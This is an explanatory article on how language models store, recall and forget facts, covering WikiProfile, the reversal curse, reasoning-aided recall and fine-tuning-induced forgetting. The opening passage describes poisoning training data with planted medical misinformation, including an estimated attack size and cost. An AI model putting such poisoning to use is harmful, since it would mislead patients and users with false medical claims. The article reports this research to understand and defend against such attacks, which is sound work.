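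The experiment used much smaller training runs than those behind today's chatbots. NYU Langone writes of injecting misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but for LLaMA 2 the study only estimated the cost of an attack. Attacking the 70-billion-parameter version, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. Both the number of articles and the amount of training text are 20 times those in the experiment with 100 billion tokens, so the estimate assumes that the share of false text determines the harm. The experiment can't confirm this for larger models.

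*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that the affected models' scores on standard medical benchmarks stayed the same while their harmful responses to adversarial prompts increased. The scores probably stayed the same largely because the false text covered a narrow subject. A medical exam of 1,000 questions might include ten on vaccines. If a model gets one more of those ten wrong, its score drops by 0.1 percentage points, which looks like noise.

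### Repairing a model that has learned a falsehood

According to Kowatek, the team tried to repair the affected models by changing the prompt, fine-tuning on instructions with good responses, and using retrieval, but none of these helped. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) also reports that neither retrieval nor adjustments after training made a difference. Both accounts are second-hand, and their general statements don't rule out small improvements.

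Prompting fails because an instruction to be accurate does not identify which of the model's associations is false. Fine-tuning has a similar weakness if none of its examples covers the planted claims. The failure of retrieval is harder to explain, because supplied profiles worked well for Hu and colleagues. But their prompts always contained the decisive fact, whereas a retrieval system first has to find it. Hu and colleagues also used far stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The medical result is therefore weak evidence about how well retrieval would correct a current model.

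A falsehood that a model has learned can also affect its answers to prompts that don't repeat the original wording. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted a false medical statement directly into a model's weights, and it affected the model's answers to prompts about other aspects of the same fact.

Cleaning the text before training would avoid the problem, but *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review, describes expert screening of such enormous datasets as impractical and far too expensive. It adds that inaccurate or outdated information online can bias a model even without an attacker.

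The NYU Langone team had more success checking the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. This filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content. However, about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless, and it left the falsehoods in the model's weights.

### Popular myths

Researchers had pointed out that language models learn falsehoods from their training text before ChatGPT existed. TruthfulQA, a test that Lin and colleagues released in 2021, consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a misconception. A model can fail the test by imitating what people write. Better pretraining alone doesn't fix this, because a model that fits its training text more closely will also fit the myths in it more closely.

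Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training after pretraining has since reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The medical experiment, where repairs failed, was different because its false claims were planted, and developers don't write examples against a claim that nobody has noticed. Popular myths are well known, so developers can write examples against them. The training text also contains many pages that debunk these myths, which gives the model a true answer to fall back on.

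### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a question could help show whether ChatGPT had stored the Holmen story, and it can also be used to check answers automatically. Kalai described an experiment that did this in the lecture that Horokh and Rizzo recorded. A model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it replied "I don't know". The experiment tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With this check, the models hallucinated less but also gave fewer correct answers.

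If a model asked twice for a birthday picks at random from 365 dates each time, its answers will match only once in 365 tries, so checking that they agree stops nearly all such guesses. If the model produces a correct fact 60% of the time, both answers will be correct in only 36% of cases, so the check also discards a good deal of real knowledge. If the model has learned a falsehood and repeats it 95% of the time, both answers will contain the falsehood in about 90% of cases, and the check will pass it as reliable.

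A stable answer can therefore be true or false. Repeating the question, even a hundred times, shows only how strongly the model favours an answer. A stable falsehood also does not have to come from false text, as the scientist questions show. Hu and colleagues tested several error detectors on the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers to the same question, scored 0.58. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between answers, scored 0.53. Many of the wrong choices were too consistent for these methods to detect. A detector that compared each answer with both scientists' full profiles scored 0.987.

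## Facts that are stored but not recalled

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often picked the wrong scientist even though it could state the decisive fact about both candidates. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the fact is missing from the weights. In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues published a test of how often facts are missing, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They concluded that the strongest models had stored nearly all the facts but could not reliably produce them when asked.

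### Ten questions about each fact

The test, called WikiProfile, has ten questions about each fact, such as the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Two of the questions check whether the model has stored the fact. One gives the model the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer, and has it continue the text, which is close to what it did in pretraining. The other gives it the same text followed by a question.

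The model must answer four questions without the text. Two are differently worded questions about where Oasis played their first gig, and two are the reverse, about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times without writing out any reasoning first and eight times with it. The paper calls this reasoning thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the roughly 4.5 million answers. The grade of a question q is

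g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

which leaves out partly correct and unclear answers. The two central definitions are

- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for **at least one** of the two questions with the Wikipedia text.
- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for **all four** open questions without the text.

Models always answer the encoding questions without reasoning, because reasoning could let them work out an answer they had not stored. Together, the definitions sort facts into five profiles, and the table shows the share of facts in each for three of the models.

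| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Passes an encoding question and answers all four others without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Passes an encoding question but needs reasoning to answer all four others | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Passes an encoding question but misses at least one other, even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
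| Encoding failure | Fails both encoding questions and does not know the fact, even with reasoning | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Fails both encoding questions but answers all four others with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without reasoning, the share of facts that were encoded but not recalled was 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. With reasoning, it fell to 11% and 12%.

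A larger model mainly stores more facts. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of the facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

The definitions themselves widen the gap between encoded and known facts, because a model needs only one success to count as encoding a fact but four to count as knowing it. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the Wikipedia text, and the results were independent, it would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though all the questions were equally hard.

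Real results are not independent, since a model that answers one wording usually answers the other, so the published figures for GPT-5 give a better idea of the effect. Without reasoning, it passed the full test for about 65% of the facts it had encoded. On the direct questions alone, it passed both wordings for 82.9% of them. About half of its apparent failures were therefore facts that it could give in the direction Wikipedia states them. For the other half, about 17% of the encoded facts, it failed at least one wording of the direct question, which is still a large share.

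Calderon and colleagues tested several of their other choices. Raising the pass mark from 0.5 to as high as 0.99 changed the percentages but not the main pattern. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 sampled answers. With eight answers per question, the uncertainty from repeated sampling was about half a percentage point either way. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. These checks support the measurements, but they did not vary the "any" and "all" rules.

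A bigger limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the 95% to 98% result comes only from Wikipedia facts. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, and even its least-visited pages cover their subjects far better than the web covered Arve Hjalmar Holmen before his complaint. GPT-5 failed on most of the AA-Omniscience questions, and nobody knows how many of those answers it had stored.

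### Rare facts and reverse questions

Models most often fail to recall facts that appear rarely in the training text. Calderon and colleagues used page views as a rough measure of rarity. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones.

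Models can also fail to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. The largest model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, the order used in training, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. Training on 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order, did not help, and neither did using larger models or adding training examples that gave other facts in both orders.

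GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In 1,573 pairs where it had correctly named a celebrity's parent, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. GPT-4's privacy training might have led it to withhold some names, but Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

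Researchers disagree about whether the reverse link, from description to name, is missing or is stored but hard to reach. Berglund and colleagues found evidence that it is missing. After training on sentences that put the name first, GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when given the description. Calderon and colleagues argue that the link is stored, because reverse questions in multiple-choice form were no harder than direct ones and were easier for nine of the 13 models.

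The multiple-choice result doesn't show that the model stored the reverse link, because once "Oasis" is among the options, the model can use the link it already has from Oasis to the Boardwalk. The two experiments also used different facts. Wikipedia facts have probably appeared in both orders in the training text, while the invented ones appeared in only one. Some reverse failures could well be failures to store a usable link.

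### Right answers that a model never gives

Other researchers have looked for stored facts inside the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or made a vehicle. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was absent. They then measured knowledge as

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

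The score can be external, such as the probability the model assigns to an answer, or internal. For the internal score, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input and estimates whether an answer is correct. If K is higher with the probe than with any external score, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The model's probabilities ranked a correct answer above a wrong one in three of eight pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

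Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, though the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Sampling more answers and choosing the best helps little in such cases. When the probe chose among the 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the correct answer was added to the list, accuracy reached 32.0%.

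A probe can pick up clues other than the fact itself. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a simple method using ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat probes when models generated their own answers. The external scores in *Inside-Out* used only the model's probabilities, so part of the probe's advantage might come from the form of the answers, which makes the 40% figure weaker evidence of hidden facts.

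Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer instead of using probes. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, and more than 40% for the largest models. But the token is also a hint, so some of the corrected answers may be guesses, just as a person told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris.

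To test whether the first token of an answer helped a model recall the fact or only guess it, they paired questions with the same type of answer. For each question, they gave the model the first token of the correct answer and that of the partner's answer. They chose pairs for which the model had assigned the two tokens similar probabilities, and used only questions where the correct token was not among its leading candidates. Four models continued the correct token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The preference is real but modest, and some of the corrected errors were probably good guesses.

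*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that different weights support the same fact in different tasks. A model that completes the Wikipedia sentence about Oasis may therefore be using weights that play little part when it answers a question about the same fact. Some facts described as stored but not recalled would then be stored in weights that mainly support another task.

### How reasoning helps recall

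In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not directly know. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded, so it seems mainly to help a model recall facts it has stored. Reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest, narrowing Gemini 3 Pro's gap between popular and rare facts from 21 to 12.5 points and GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

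Asking a model to think step by step is not always enough for reliable recall. When told to do this, Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning, more often got at least one out of eight answers right, but less often got nearly all eight right.

Reasoning can help even with questions that have no steps to work through, like the one about Oasis. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons. The first is extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the simpler EntityQuestions. The sentence contains no facts, but each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before it answers. Using the sentence just once helped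 less, and very long repetitions were counterproductive.

The second reason is that related facts make the answer easier to recall. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and put the facts from that list into the prompt, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. The model still answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

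On EntityQuestions, a short list of the facts in the full reasoning worked as well as the full reasoning over repeated attempts and used much less computation.

### When reasoning misleads

The model writes these helpful facts itself, so some are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning texts per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the texts with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with a false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

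Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. Comparing texts for the same question removes the effect of difficulty, and a smaller difference remained. Lines fitted to success with false facts against success without them had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean that false facts had no effect.

Keeping only reasoning texts whose facts were all true would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This filter would be of little use in a product, because a system that can search the web to check the reasoning could search for the answer instead. Checking the facts would be more useful in training, where a developer could reward true intermediate facts and then run the finished model without search.

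### Repairing access to a stored fact

Suppose a model cannot say which band first played at the Boardwalk, although it completes the Wikipedia sentence correctly. Training on that sentence again would only strengthen a completion the model already gives. The 30 wordings in the GPT-3 experiment suggest that paraphrases would not help either if they all put Oasis first. Varied wording matters when teaching a model facts, and here the order has to vary too. Training on a sentence that starts with the Boardwalk might fix the answer to this question, but it would not help with the thousands of other facts that have the same problem.

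Full retraining on corrected text would not remove the reversal curse either, in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to recall that B is A. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. They instead train on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. This greatly improved answers to reverse questions, but it changes how developers train a model, so it is hardly suitable for correcting an existing one.

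Training a model to search its memory better could help with many facts at once. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to reward a model for reasoning that led to correct answers on trivia questions. Performance rose by 9.9% on TriviaQA, the set used for training, and by 4.2% on Natural Questions, but by only 0.6% on SimpleQA. The skill carries over to other question sets, though apparently only a little when the facts are obscure. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) also attributes such gains to better access, because an ordinary model got much of the same benefit from detailed instructions on how to search its memory.

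Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained models to write down missing facts before answering. Each question came with a few related facts from documents, but never the answer. The reward depended on whether an unchanged copy of the model could then answer correctly with the added facts. A second stage trained the model to answer directly. For a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, average accuracy on four unfamiliar question sets rose from 27.6% to 38.9%. However, the untrained model did nearly as well, at 38.2%, with RECITE, a prompting method in which the model first writes out relevant passages from memory.

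Retrieval can help whether a fact is missing from the model or stored but not recalled. GPT-4 easily reverses a statement that is in its prompt, so a retrieved page about Oasis would let it answer questions in either direction. Training a model to abstain is less suitable for stored facts, even if a benchmark gives credit for declining, because the model might have reached the answer with a few lines of reasoning.

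To choose between these remedies, a developer has to know whether the model has stored the fact. Running all of WikiProfile on a frontier model costs about 500 dollars, much less than any training run. But the encoding questions need a passage like the one the model learned from. Wikipedia supplies that passage for Oasis, but if a fact appeared once on a page that has since disappeared, the developer may have no way to run the test.

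## Fine-tuning on new facts and the loss of old ones

The obvious way to add a missing fact to a model is to fine-tune it on the question and the right answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the facts a model has already stored. Their model learned new facts slowly, and as it did, it began to give wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. They call these errors hallucinations, but a more exact name is factual forgetting, the loss during fine-tuning of correct answers the model gave before.

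### Sorting facts by what the model knows

The experiment used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" Before any fine-tuning, the team asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four sample questions and answers. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 more answers drawn at random according to its probabilities. These 170 attempts sorted the facts into four groups:

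- Highly known (24% of the facts): the top answer is right with all ten prompts.
- Maybe known (23%): the top answer is right with some prompts.
- Weakly known (17%): the top answer is never right, but at least one of the random answers is.
- Unknown (36%): all 170 answers are wrong.

"Unknown" is an approximation, since a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it in 1,000 attempts. It was a good approximation here, because after fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

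The team then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 examples with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the sets. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, or passes through the examples, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples did almost no harm. With training continued to 50 epochs, accuracy fell, and it fell further the more unknown examples the set contained. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy (in per cent):

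accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. The drop was largest when every example was unknown. Accuracy on highly known facts fell from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

Fine-tuning on familiar facts improved accuracy because it taught the model to use knowledge it already had. Maybe-known facts were the most useful, improving accuracy on other maybe-known facts without reducing it on well-known ones.

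Developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early, removing the unknown examples, or changing the answers in those examples to "I don't know". These methods don't help a developer who wants to correct the model, because it learns few or none of the new facts.

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, that fine-tuning was much less effective than retrieval for teaching a model about recent events. Mistral 7B scored 48.1% unaided on multiple-choice questions about events after its training cutoff. It scored 50.4% after training on the relevant Wikipedia text, 58.8% after training on several paraphrases of that text, and 87.5% when a search put passages from it in the prompt.

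### What 8,000 new facts cost

Kaplan and colleagues returned to the question in 2026, using Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They sorted facts by the same method but kept only the two extremes, training the models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. The facts were of four types: the country a place is in, a country's capital, a work's language, and a work's country of origin. They tested the models on other highly known facts of the same types, which they had held out of training. One country's capital can't be worked out from another's, so a wrong answer on a held-out fact means the model has lost something it knew.

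The smallest model learned the question format in the first epoch or two, and its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. Held-out accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them all. Without the unknown facts in the training set, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96% throughout, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. The two larger models ended at 85% to 86% with the unknown facts and 95% to 97% without them.

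Accuracy fell more on less firmly known facts. On maybe-known facts, the smallest model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. On weakly known facts, it fell from around 16% to below 5% when the model was trained only on highly known facts, but hardly changed when it was trained on the full mixture. So even fine-tuning on true, familiar facts can do some harm. It may strengthen a way of recalling facts that works for highly known ones but makes weakly known ones harder to recall.

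The researchers then tried selective freezing, which holds some weights fixed and trains the rest. The table gives the smallest model's final accuracy on each group of facts.

| Layers trained | New facts | Known facts in the training set | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
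| All, without the unknown facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model kept its old facts because it learned almost no new ones. Training other combinations of layers or their parts followed the same pattern. When only the part of each feed-forward layer that produces its output was trained, the model learned 8.6% of the new facts and was 91.8% accurate on the old ones. When only the part that receives the input was trained, it learned 24.2% of the new facts and was 88.3% accurate on the old ones.

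Freezing is useful for a company that wants to teach a model a format or tone without teaching it new facts. It takes more care in larger models. Training all the weights in the attention layers still taught the 7- and 8-billion-weight models enough new facts to cause forgetting, so the researchers had to restrict training to one of the weight tables within attention.

### Habit, capacity or interference

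Fine-tuning may cause the loss by teaching the model to guess. It rewards the model for answering every question, including those it has no basis for answering, so the model may guess more often, even about things it knows. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation because training on questions like "Where is this place?" also lowered accuracy on unrelated ones like "Who founded this company?", though by less. Another possible explanation is that the model has run out of capacity, so new facts push out old ones. Both explanations imply that unknown facts should do the same damage whatever they are about.

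If interference causes the loss of old facts, new facts would mainly damage old facts that the model represents in a similar way. New facts about a subject quite unlike anything the model knows would do little harm.

To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some models learned names that resemble real ones, such as Bergadena, made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others learned random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question, countries and training procedure were the same for both groups, and the number of places ranged from 1,000 to a million.

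The models learned all of the invented facts in both conditions. Training on a million city-like names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, whereas training on identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every size. The answers paired with the invented places made little difference. At a million facts, accuracy fell by 38 to 41 points with city-like names and by 4 points with identifiers, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or more identifiers.

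A habit of answering does not easily explain this, because both groups of models had equal practice in answering questions about places they had not seen before. Capacity does not explain it either, at least in this range, because a small model learned a million identifiers with almost no forgetting. A model closer to its capacity limit could behave differently. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that limited capacity sets a lower bound on forgetting.

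Identifiers are so strange that the model might handle them as a separate task, so the researchers also built intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for each kind of name and those for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Each model then learned 10,000 invented facts.

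| Invented names | Average similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

The loss grows step by step with the similarity, as it would under interference, whereas a separate task would more naturally produce a sudden jump. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the in-between names contain the same odd pieces as the identifiers.

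Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a different account in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and found that learning unknown facts weakened the models' attention to the name in the question. The damage spread more through similar wording than through similar meaning. Accuracy dropped by 16.6% on tasks that shared most of their wording with the training task but had a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Penalising changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the damage.

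Wording may well explain why forgetting spreads to questions about other subjects, which Kaplan and colleagues did not test with their invented places. It can't explain the contrast between Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee, because the questions differed only in the name. The two mechanisms could easily operate together.

### How learning about Bergadena changes the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues also offer a theory of why similarity matters. It treats everything the model has stored as a single table of weights, W. Each subject x has a vector k(x) inside the model, called its key. Each possible answer y has a direction u(y), and the further the model's output points in that direction, the higher the answer's score. Storing a fact adds the product of the two to the table:

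W = sum over all stored subjects x of u(answer to x) · k(x)ᵀ

When someone asks about x, the score of answer y is

s(y, x) = u(y)ᵀ · W · k(x)

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. If all keys were at right angles, a question about Milan would bring up only the answer stored for Milan. Because keys overlap, it also brings up faint traces of the answers stored for other cities.

Now the developer fine-tunes the model on the statement that Bergadena is in Greece. Training raises the score of the right answer and lowers every answer's score in proportion to the probability that the model currently gives it. A single step of size η therefore changes the table by

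ΔW = η · (u(Greece) − ū) · k(Bergadena)ᵀ

where ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by those probabilities. Once the model is sure that Bergadena is in Greece, ū is nearly equal to u(Greece), and further steps change almost nothing. This fits the experiment, where forgetting stopped when the model had learned all the new facts.

The change was meant for Bergadena, but the table is shared. For a question about Milan, the score of answer y moves by

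u(y)ᵀ · ΔW · k(Milan) = η · u(y)ᵀ(u(Greece) − ū) · k(Bergadena)ᵀk(Milan)

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys, which alone determines how much of the push towards Greece reaches Milan. The rest of the expression produces that push and would be the same for any previously learned city. Loc_fcfb46ee can push towards Greece just as hard, but less of the push reaches Milan because Loc_fcfb46ee's key overlaps less with Milan's.

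Enough pushes of this kind will make Greece more probable than Italy, and the model will then place Milan in Greece. There is some outside evidence that new answers displace old ones in this way. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned twenty facts one after another, and 68.8% of its wrong answers about facts it had lost contained material from a fact it learned later.

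The amount of forgetting need not be proportional to the overlap. Average similarity is 1.6 times as high for city-like names as for identifiers, but forgetting is five times as high. One reason is that an answer changes only when another answer's score exceeds its own. Suppose that for Milan, Italy's score is 2 points above Greece's, and that each of three training steps moves Bergadena's scores by 1 point in favour of Greece. With an overlap of 0.7, each step reduces Italy's lead for Milan by 0.7 points, so Greece is ahead after the third. With half that overlap, Italy still leads by almost a point after three steps, and a test would show no forgetting.

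With thousands of new facts, the pushes favour many different countries and partly cancel. The theory adds them up as one would a random walk, and arrives at

probability of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η · √(S/d)) )

where m is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning, d is the length of the key vectors, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. The function g falls as its argument rises. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their overlap with old ones and the step size, and decrease with the model's initial confidence. The last point agrees with the heavier losses among maybe-known facts.

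The formula gets one comparison wrong. With the average similarities from the table, S is roughly 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, for a million identifiers, and 10,000 × 0.71², or about 5,000, for 10,000 city-like names. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative, good for predicting which condition forgets more but not by how much, yet here it fails to predict even the order. Perhaps much of the 0.45 comes from a direction that nearly all the model's vectors share. Pushes along that direction would affect every old fact alike, and they might largely cancel because the invented places were spread evenly over the countries. If so, average cosine similarity is too crude a measure of the overlap that causes forgetting.

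### Self-distillation

Distillation means training one model to imitate the probabilities that another produces. In self-distillation, the model imitates an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and then saved a frozen copy as the "teacher". They continued training on known and unknown facts together, with the loss

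L = L(task) + λ · L(distill)

L(distill) = τ² · average over tokens of KL( softmax(z(teacher)/τ) ‖ softmax(z(student)/τ) )

The first term is ordinary text prediction, which rewards the right answer. In the second, z stands for the scores a model gives to all possible next tokens, and softmax turns them into probabilities. KL measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and is zero when they are identical. The temperature τ, set at 0.5, gives more weight to the leading candidates, and λ, set at 1, balances the two terms. To learn that Bergadena is in Greece, the model still has to raise the probability of Greece, but the second term penalizes every other change in its predictions.

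With this method, final accuracy on held-out facts was 90.8%, about 2 points below the peak, compared with 78.0% after standard fine-tuning. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, about a point less than before. Results for the two larger models were similar, with held-out accuracy of about 95%.

Limiting changes to the weights achieved much less. Four such methods were tested, including a penalty on moving away from the saved weights and LoRA, which trains small added tables instead of the full ones. At their best settings, they ended between 80% and 83% on held-out facts. A possible explanation from the theory is that a penalty on the size of ΔW does not depend on which old keys ΔW overlaps with, so it restricts harmless and harmful changes equally. Self-distillation, by contrast, directly penalises the changes in answers that interference causes.

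Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked almost as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. So the important thing is to preserve the teacher's ranking of plausible answers. In the second, the vectors of held-out places in a middle layer moved by about 5% in the first epoch, whatever the model was learning. The movement later reached 11% with city-like names and standard fine-tuning, but stayed near 5% with identifiers or with self-distillation.

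Other methods also reduce forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues use the same model, given a worked example in its prompt, as the teacher. They report higher accuracy on new tasks than standard fine-tuning, with much less forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) limits each update to selected entries in a memory layer, which is a finer version of freezing. Dang and colleagues put a small batch of known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and it recovered even for types of fact that the batch did not cover. The model may therefore still store at least some forgotten facts but fail to recall them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) also reports that lost facts returned without any retraining on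 them.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only in passing. They did this because real fine-tuning data rarely consists of 16,000 questions, half of them about facts new to the model. They tested the smallest model on 229 related facts that it had learned well. With standard fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% after three epochs, then fell to 79.5% after five. After five epochs, it was 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training.

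The drop from the peak under standard fine-tuning is about 17 questions, and the two remedies differ by only two. Stopping after the third epoch would also have avoided the loss, as in the 2024 experiment. The model remained generally useful after either remedy. A larger model, used as a judge, rated its responses above reference answers 50.5% of the time after standard fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training, compared with 38.8% before any fine-tuning. Repeated runs varied by a point or two, so among the three methods, only the lower score of attention-only training is likely to reflect a real difference.

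### Small models, short answers and old mistakes

Kaplan and colleagues tested only models with at most 8 billion weights and no training in reasoning. Dang and colleagues confirmed their key findings on a model with 32 billion weights, so the damage is not confined to the smallest models. Larger models might still have more capacity to distinguish similar names. Models that reason before answering might recover some of the facts that seem lost, as they do with other facts they have stored but can't state directly.

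The answers were also short, usually a single name. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers from a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they split 3,468 training responses into separate claims, tested the model on each one, and rewrote the responses without the claims it could not recall. When the model trained on the rewritten responses was asked for biographies of 500 people, evidence supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% for the model trained on the original responses. But it declined to write about 252 of the people, compared with 4 for the other model, and the total number of supported claims was half as large.

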